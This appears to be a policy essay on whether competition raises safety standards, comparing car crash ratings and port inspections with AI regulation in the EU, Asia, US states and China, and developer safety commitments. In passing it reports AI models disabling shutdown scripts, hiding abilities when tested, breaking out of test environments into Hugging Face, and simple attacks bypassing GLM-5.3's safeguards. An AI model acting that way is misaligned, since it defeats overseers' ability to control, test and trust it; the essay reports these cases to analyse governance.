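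The best evidence that the ratings helped is how carmakers responded to bad results. Chery redesigned an airbag that had failed to protect a child's head, and Euro NCAP then raised two Chery models to five stars. MG redesigned a seat latch and recalled cars after a test failure, according to Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025*. Both companies raised their standards to win buyers who could have chosen a competitor, so these cases meet the first two conditions of the test for a race to the top. The third condition is harder to establish because Chinese carmakers also gained experience and money over those 20 years, and nobody knows how safe their cars would have become without the ratings. The competition was also between companies, and it worked without any government having to tighten its law.

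The case has other limits. BYD modified its smallest car extensively for Europe, so buyers in China may not get the same protection. *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test* explains that the Chinese cars scored well because their makers fitted enough safety technology as standard, not because they were safer in a crash than European cars. A rating also covers only what its designers thought to measure. Euro NCAP had never seen a seat fail the way the MG's did, and its scoring system had no way to deduct points for it, so the car kept its four stars.

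A safety test can also look like protectionism. After the 2009 result, The Truth About Cars' *Brilliance Turned Into Meteorite* (2009) accused ADAC of favouring German manufacturers and pointed out that the car was legal to sell. But Chinese makers later did well in tests run in Europe, which would have been unlikely if the tests had served only to keep them out.

### Ship registries and port inspections

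Shipping started from a worse position. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and the vessel then flies that country's flag and follows its rules. DeSombre explains in *Flagging Standards* that states that want the income from registration can compete by being lax. The ITF, an international federation of transport workers' unions, notes that owners who choose a more reputable flag can be at a competitive disadvantage. This is the same problem as Delaware's, but the harm includes drowned sailors and oil spills, often far from the state that collects the fees.

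Ports supplied the pressure to meet safety standards that had been missing. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, the maritime authorities of 27 mostly European countries inspect foreign ships, detain those with serious defects and sometimes ban a ship from their ports. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans. The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on detentions over the past three years.

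The lists compare each flag with an allowable detention rate of 7%. According to Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), the calculation also leaves a margin for chance. If inspectors have checked N of a flag's ships, the flag is on the white list when its detentions are below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Panama had 5,731 inspections, so 7% would be 401 detentions. Subtracting the margin gives a white list limit of 369, and Panama was below it with 338. The black list limit is 7% plus the margin.

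| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The lists affect business because port authorities use them to judge how risky a ship is and concentrate their inspections on risky ships. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has provided evidence of an audit under the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. A registry with a good record can therefore offer owners fewer delays. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which run open registries that accept foreign owners, are all now on the white list. They still compete for customers,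 but they would lose some if they became known for lax standards.

However, this competition brings poor performers up to an agreed minimum without pushing the best ones to keep improving. Inspectors check ships against international conventions, so governments had to agree on a common standard first. A flag that is already on the white list gets little from the system for improving further.

Recent results are mixed. The black list had 14 flags in 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and has ten now. But the share of inspections that end in detention rose from 2.94% in 2020 to 4.18% in 2025, well above the level just before the pandemic. Around the Black Sea it reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The detention rate is an imperfect guide to the whole fleet,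 since inspectors look for bad ships. Results from the Paris agreement's Asian and Pacific counterpart are more positive. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* describes a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate.

Some owners have also found ways around the system. The Paris authorities report more false flags and fraudulent certificates. They also report substandard ships that pass along their coasts without calling at a port, so nobody can inspect them. The economist Vuillemey found that shipping firms put individual vessels into separate companies and use special flags for a ship's last voyage to the scrapyard, largely to evade responsibility.

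### Where standards did not rise

Cars and ships are favourable cases for a race to the top. The wider research that Vogel and Kagan reviewed gives little support to a race to the top or to the bottom as a general rule. Strict environmental law has had little effect on where firms locate, mainly because compliance is a modest part of their costs. Air quality in large cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States improved as trade grew. This is evidence against a race to the bottom, but the cities could have cleaned up their air for domestic reasons.

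Some standards may have stayed low. The scholar Porter argued that rapidly industrialising countries were "stuck at the bottom", because each hesitated to enforce its environmental law for fear of losing business to other poor countries. Porter offered no systematic evidence for this. The claim is also hard to test, because when foreign competition deters a government from tightening a rule, there is no record of the stricter rule.

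California's own influence seems to have been narrow. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the overall cost of pollution control under American states' rules between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Their measure covers far more than cars, so the result fits the view that the California effect applies mostly to products.

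A large economy can also refuse to follow. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its own rules and lost an important export market, because changing how it raised cattle would have cost too much. The same could happen between the United States and China, both of which have large home markets.

The closest parallel to catastrophic risk may come from finance. Beth Simmons, a political scientist whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, compared rules on how much capital banks must hold with rules against money laundering. Other countries had reason to copy strict capital rules, because sound banks attract investors, but no such reason to copy the rules on money laundering, because a lax financial centre keeps the business while the harm falls elsewhere. Standards on money laundering rose because the dominant financial centres, which suffered from lax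 rules elsewhere, used international institutions to press the others.

### Which of these features AI has

Cars and ships became safer where an outsider could run a test and publish a result that a non-expert could use. AI has outside tests, such as the joint British and American study of Kimi K3, but no agreed equivalent of a star rating, and buyers may find it hard to judge what the results mean. The MG seat is also a warning for AI, because a new model's most serious failures may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

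For trade to raise safety standards, someone also has to be able to refuse the product. A driver can buy another car, and a port can turn a ship away. Governments can exclude an AI supplier from public contracts or block a service that runs on the supplier's computers. They have much less control over an open-weight model, because people can download it and run it on their own computers.

Trade raises safety standards only when those who can refuse an unsafe product or ship have a reason to, as they do when they would suffer the harm themselves. A car buyer may be hurt in a crash, and a port state may have a wreck on its coast. AI buyers are similarly exposed if a system is unreliable or fails to protect their data. But catastrophic risk falls mostly on people outside the sale, which makes it closer to money laundering. If Simmons's comparison carries over, standards against catastrophic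 risk will rise mainly when the states that fear the harm press the others, and much less through buyers' choices.

AI also only partly meets Vogel's and Bradford's conditions. Some of the most important precautions concern how a company develops a model, including how securely it runs its internal tests. Customers using OpenAI's finished products could not have detected the weak containment behind the Hugging Face break-in, just as a builder cannot tell from a steel beam what kind of furnace made it. Training a separate frontier model for each market would be very expensive, which favours a single standard. But a developer can cheaply vary the filters and usage limits around the model by country, much as BYD built a safer version of its small car for Europe. These opposing incentives affect how far the EU's AI Act can spread through companies alone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*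 (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined both this route and imitation by foreign governments while the law was still a proposal.

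## Which AI safety rules other states have copied

Smuha argued in 2021 that the race to develop AI was also starting a race to regulate it. Governments had watched other countries adopt laws like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and hoped to gain the same influence over AI by regulating it first. They were counting on Vogel's California effect, in which exporters that already meet a strict foreign rule lobby their own governments to adopt it. Smuha added that governments had a reason to hurry, because the first country to regulate writes the rules and its companies have already adapted by the time others follow.

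Smuha thought the race could raise protection or lower it. In 2019 the G20, which includes the United States and China, endorsed a set of AI ethics principles, and Smuha saw this as a sign that national approaches were converging. But countries with different values might agree only on protections that the least protective of them could accept.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) add that governments also use privacy and intellectual property law in the same contest, and that companies try to shape the rules in their own favour. If national rules differ, companies can move work to the laxest country, but they may also face conflicting duties. Lancieri et al. expect groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, though the stakes are high enough to push many governments to act alone.

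A copied rule is weak evidence of a race. The government may have wanted to outdo a rival, but its exporters may equally have wanted one rule for all their markets, or its drafters may have found it easier to reuse an existing text. It also matters which provisions the drafters copied, because many AI laws use the word "risk" without requiring anyone to check whether a model could help build a weapon.

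### The two halves of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The rules that date from the original proposal sort AI systems by use. They ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers added specific duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and these have applied since August 2025.

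Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of large cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and longer,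 up to 15 days, for other kinds of harm. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law.

The second half of the law therefore covers catastrophic risk, while the first mostly covers product safety and individual rights. Foreign governments have copied the first half most, and they could read it for more than four years before the duties for general-purpose models applied.

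### Adopters in Asia

| Country | Law | In force | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Promotes AI and expects companies to cooperate, with no fines |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" uses and for very large models |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | March 2026 | Sorts systems into high, medium and low risk |

South Korea's law comes closest to the European duties on frontier AI. Its "high-impact" category resembles Europe's high-risk uses, and it requires labels on generated content. Developers of the largest models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system to monitor safety incidents. But the government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and expected few or no models to reach it at first. The maximum fine is 30 million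 won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The law formally covers catastrophic risk, but a large developer would lose little by ignoring it.

Vietnam copied mainly the European terms for risk levels. It classifies systems largely by the harm their use could do to people's lives, health and rights, or to public interests. This suits a medical tool better than a general-purpose model, whose most dangerous use may be one its developer never intended. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, is also most similar to the European one in its list of banned uses.

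Japan looked at the same European text but chose a law that relies on companies' cooperation. Under it, the government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this preference for non-binding rules as typical of "middle powers", a group that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Canada did propose binding rules in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

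Imitation explains these laws better than rivalry does. None of the adopters was competing with the EU to be the safest supplier of frontier models. Trade may have played a part in South Korea, whose exporters already have to meet European rules, but an exporter that wanted its domestic competitors to face the same costs would have lobbied for stronger penalties than the Korean law contains. The Korean government also presented its law as a way to promote the industry. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds the same emphasis in many countries, with development becoming the main theme of national AI policy since 2025 and security losing ground.

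### From Biden's order to three state laws

The clearest case of governments hurrying to regulate AI before one another came in autumn 2023. On 30 October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers the same day, and Britain opened its AI Safety Summit two days later. In Verfassungsblog's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023), Smuha argued that the timing was deliberate because the United States "could not lag behind" when the EU was about to finish its AI Act and China was already enforcing its own rules.

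This reading fits the idea of a race, since each government wanted its approach to become the model for others. But most of the competitors were allies, and the race left no lasting federal duty because President Trump rescinded the order at the start of his second term.

California and New York then passed laws that CERRE describes as broadly consistent with Biden's approach. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include a model helping with weapons of mass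 destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also assess the catastrophic risk from models they use only internally and send the state summaries of these assessments. The law therefore covers the stage of development when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

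New York's RAISE Act shows that copying can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. In June 2025, before California had finished its law, New York's legislature passed a version of the act that banned the release of a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December, after agreeing with legislators to bring the text close to California's. They removed the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

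Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has similar content but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In less than a year, three states adopted duties on catastrophic risk, and the last added outside checks that the first had left out. This is the best example so far of AI safety rules getting stricter as they spread. But all three states are in one country, and none was trying to take buyers or allies from another. They had a common text to work from and a federal government that had left them free to legislate. New York's law also applies to models that developers offer there, wherever they built them, so the state had little reason to fear that developers would move away. Washington and Beijing can't count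 on similar protection against a rival's military or export industry.

European influence on California is harder to judge. SB 53 and the EU code both require safety frameworks and incident reports, and cover loss of control. But leading developers had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, so California and the EU could each have taken the idea from the companies.

One episode resembles the lobbying in Smuha's argument. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom and suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. But OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of duties, whereas Smuha's exporters want their local competitors to bear the same cost. California didn't adopt the suggestion about the EU code, but the letter shows how trade could spread a standard from one government to another. A company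 that already meets one strict rule has a reason to ask other governments for the same rule, and an equally good reason to oppose anything stricter.

### China's binding rules

China put binding AI rules on companies long before most other countries did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and rules on deepfakes and generative AI followed in 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, ahead of data privacy and discrimination. The duties these rules put on companies were therefore not mainly meant to prevent mass harm.

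The Chinese rules are also the best evidence that China borrows from the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced how Chinese academics, journalists and companies followed foreign debates as the rules developed. These groups analysed New York City's requirements for transparent algorithms and a BuzzFeed deepfake video, and adapted what they found useful, whether it came "from a geopolitical friend or foe". Chinese companies also persuaded regulators to replace "deepfakes" in the text with the milder term "deep synthesis".

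Examples of other governments borrowing from China are much harder to find. Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that Western commentators often dismissed China's rules as irrelevant or saw them only as a geopolitical move. It argued that other governments could learn from how the rules work even if they rejected the content. When two governments adopt similar rules, the dates can't settle who learned from whom. China required labels on some deepfakes from January 2020, and the European Commission proposed a similar duty in April 2021, but both had seen the same fake videos, so the Commission may have been responding to those rather than copying China.

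More recent Chinese rules raise the same problem. In April 2026 five Chinese agencies issued final rules on AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, two months before the first Chinese draft, but concern about children is enough to explain both. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the research firm Concordia AI, compares the final Chinese rules with the draft. The final rules are stricter in that they ban virtual partners for minors, but looser in that they no longer require a person to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. Domestic pressures led to both changes.

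China has no general AI law. The legislature included one in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the cabinet had put faster work on comprehensive legislation on its agenda for the year. On 3 November an official of the state planning agency repeated that promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

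Several groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts of a Chinese AI law. One from Nanjing University is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later rules, so it is far less comprehensive than the EU AI Act. Like the EU Act, though, it lists prohibited uses and then high-risk ones, including critical infrastructure, courts, education and employment. It also borrows the phrase "systemic risk", but applies it partly to systems capable of "social mobilization", a concern about public order that has little to do with the European definition. AI Safety in China reports that leading scholars have raised extreme risks in their proposals for the law. In April 2026, however, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

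### Loss of control in China's safety framework

China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. The framework comes from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, and each new version has devoted more space to loss of control.

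The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two versions of China's AI safety framework. The 2024 version said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles.

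TC260 made other additions in 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. For loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" and a one-click way to stop a system in an emergency. It also gave the first authoritative Chinese account of the dangers of open-weight models, including the possibility that criminals would use them to train malicious ones. To address these dangers, it recommended only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

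TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. A box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case matches the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. The preface says AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human control. The framework also calls for research towards agreed international norms on catastrophic risk, but the same opening section makes innovation the first priority.

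The framework matters because voluntary guidance in China can quickly become rules. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the framework's first version, and standards for labelling generated content were in force by the autumn of 2025. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. But the guidelines deal mostly with practical failures, and no Chinese law yet requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risk before release the way the EU does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 version,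 suggests this is because the regulator became cautious about new binding law after the rules on generative AI, and used the yearly framework to keep its influence.

Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks rivalry shapes Chinese policy as a whole. Schaefer sees China's tighter rules as part of a contest, lasting a decade or more, over whose technology developing countries use and who sets the global rules. The China Media Project, a research group, is more suspicious of the motive. It argues that China's leaders see AI above all as a way to raise the country's standing, and that serious safety failures remain uncorrected despite the many regulations. Parts of the 2026 framework support both readings. It promotes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a forum for global rules, and it lists foreign export controls on chips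 and software among the security risks of AI.

But in the passages on loss of control, TC260 was following China's own leader. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI. The framework's principle on loss of control lists the same measures in the same order.

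The framework's release date also has little to do with diplomacy. According to Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), China released the 2026 version at the opening of its national cybersecurity week, the same annual event as the year before, although this was also shortly before Xi met Trump. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that the framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it comes with an English translation.

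Fear of the rival's technology may still have mattered. On 13 September, the day before the release, China's minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Such a threat gives China a reason to strengthen its defences whether or not anyone abroad rewards it for doing so. Chinese experts have disagreed about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. In a report covered by AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

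### What has crossed between the rivals

Evidence about AI risks has spread between the United States and China more easily than laws have. Much of the early research on models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities came from Western groups testing American systems, and TC260 now cites such behaviour, without naming any company, as a reason for Chinese precautions. American developers may therefore influence Chinese standards when they publish their own failures. Learning from a rival in this way would count towards a race to the top only if China then tried to do better in order to gain something from the United States, or if the United States responded with a stricter rule.

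None of the three American state laws takes its main duties from a Chinese rule. California modeled its law most closely on Biden's executive order and the developers' own frameworks. CERRE does find, however, that the Trump administration has moved closer to the Chinese model by asserting state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to win the race with China. A government can use such influence to demand safer models or to speed up their development.

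The two countries' rules have nevertheless become more alike. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points to a "shared instinct" among governments and laboratories that someone should test for a few extreme dangers before a model is released. Shared fear of those dangers could explain that agreement without any copying.

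Wu's *Techno-Federalism* offers another explanation. Technology companies increasingly help to make the rules in both China and the United States, and Wu argues that this has led both countries towards a similar patchwork of national, local and private regulation. The drafting record is consistent with this, since TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei among other contributors in the 2025 framework, and California turned American developers' safety frameworks into a legal duty. If companies are the common source, the two governments' rules can converge without either copying the other, and those rules will tend to require what the leading developers already know how to do.

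## Safety commitments signed by Chinese and Western developers

Companies can also try to start a race to the top themselves. Anthropic's leaders have said they expect that when one developer adopts a safety practice, customers, employees and the public will ask its competitors why they haven't done the same, and the competitors will follow. Their usual example is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of that year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also dates the start of voluntary publication to September 2023.

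A race to the top requires more than imitation. A company that publishes a safety framework only to avoid looking careless has no reason to make it better than its competitors' frameworks.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments tried to spread the practice internationally at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and six came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand.

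The text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out three outcomes:

1. Companies manage the risks of their models. They assess each model before release, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
2. Companies are accountable for doing this, which means assigning people, responsibilities and money to it.
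3. Companies are open about how they do it. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or give away too much commercial information, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The most demanding promise, part of the first outcome, is that a company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). But each company sets its own thresholds and can change its approach later if it publishes the reasons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but said regulation would have to accompany it.

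The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, Britain added the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so these three signed both texts. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of either.

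Singer found that some of the wording was identical to that of the Seoul commitments and concluded that they had probably inspired it directly. In Singer's view, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching its own version in the Communist Party's language. For example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit. Singer hoped that more Chinese developers would now sign the Seoul commitments. Only MiniMax and 01.AI did so before the Paris summit, and the total number of signatories was still 20 in September 2025.

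| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | By the company and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By expert teams, before a release or update |
| Thresholds | Companies define them, explain them and give examples | Companies set "realistic" risk baselines |
| Halting | No development or release if risks stay too high | No clause |
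| Transparency | A published safety framework, plus each model's abilities and limits | Safety measures, plus each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Open-weight models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data | No clause on training or user data | Checks for poisoned training data, encryption and access controls |
| Computer systems | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Regular attack drills and a plan for incidents |

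Both texts call for red-teaming, but they focus testing on different dangers. The Chinese text calls for companies to test large models mainly for their general abilities and their performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests largely concern reliability, whereas the Seoul text is about severe risks. The Chinese text comes closest to severe risks when it calls for companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but it doesn't specify what they should do if they find any.

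A Chinese baseline is also weaker than a Seoul threshold, because nothing has to happen when a model crosses the baseline. Singer suggested that Beijing, which wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, might see red lines as too restrictive.

The Chinese text is stronger on open-weight models, at least in principle. The Seoul text covers the protection of weights a company wants to keep secret but has no specific rule for a company that gives them away, even though Meta was already doing so. The Chinese text has a clause on this problem but leaves companies to decide which measures are appropriate.

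In July 2025 China's new AI safety association issued a revised version with seven commitments instead of six. It added international cooperation and the prevention of misuse in high-risk settings, but dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements and still had no halting clause. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. The absence may be only weak evidence that DeepSeek had abandoned its earlier promise, because the association is a network of research institutions and its members launched the new text.

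### Who has published what

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Others | 6 | 3 |

The two American exceptions were Inflection AI, which had published nothing, and IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices. France's Mistral had not published a framework either, so developers in both China and the West missed the deadline.

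These figures overstate compliance, because a company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, checked the frameworks just after the deadline and found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

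The Chinese commitments have more signatories and are easier to meet. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that drafted the commitments. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices, such as how they organised their safety teams, tested their models and responded to emergencies. That is an average of fewer than three examples per company for six commitments. CAICT suggested further testing to check that the disclosures were true and the measures worked.

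The signatories did not explicitly commit to publishing test results, and few do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, at least seven of which had signed the commitments. Many of those releases came before the commitments, and later releases without published results did not necessarily break them.

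### Whether any Chinese signatory has complied with Seoul

In 2025 AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This was probably still true in early December 2026. METR listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as having no safety framework in late 2025, and there is no sign that any of them has published one since. The evidence is weakest for MiniMax and 01.AI, because METR's list is about a year old.

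In August 2026, Zhipu did become more careful in one respect, delaying publication of the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

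Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and said that the same attacks had failed against its own safeguarded models. A Seoul framework would have set out in advance what level of cyberattack capability Zhipu considered intolerable. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the release broke the company's promise to halt.

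The Chinese document closest to what the Seoul text requires comes from DeepSeek, which never signed it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available and places it in one of three tiers, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains:

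- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against its red lines and reduce the risks, and an ethics committee must approve the release of the weights.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it has written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines.

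Under its policy, DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. This matches roughly half of the Seoul promise, which also covers development. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Both of these differences from the Seoul promise also weaken the policy.

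The tiers also make DeepSeek's caution depend on its competitors. Suppose a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If another company then releases a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as dangerous. If competitors instead hold back their most dangerous models, more of DeepSeek's models will fall into the stricter tiers. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment imitated their rivals in much the same way.

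Comparing models this way is defensible, since a weaker model adds little danger when attackers can already download a stronger one. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

### Why companies sign

A good reputation abroad is one possible motive. The Chinese text describes voluntary commitments as key to earning "the trust of the global community". In the 2025 version, the English refers to the trust of the international community, but the Chinese refers only to the trust of society. Its drafters evidently wanted foreigners to notice the commitments, but presented them to Chinese readers as a domestic matter.

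If Chinese companies had mainly wanted a better reputation abroad, more of them would probably have signed the Seoul text, which was known there, and published a framework. Some may see publication as a risk. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, cited a report that DeepSeek had quietly tested its systems for frontier risks. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies kept such work private to avoid damaging market confidence, since the authorities were watching for threats from AI. One of them, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said that American developers published risk assessments partly to help them raise money. If so, domestic investors are rewarding American companies for openness, and that incentive doesn't require competition between states.

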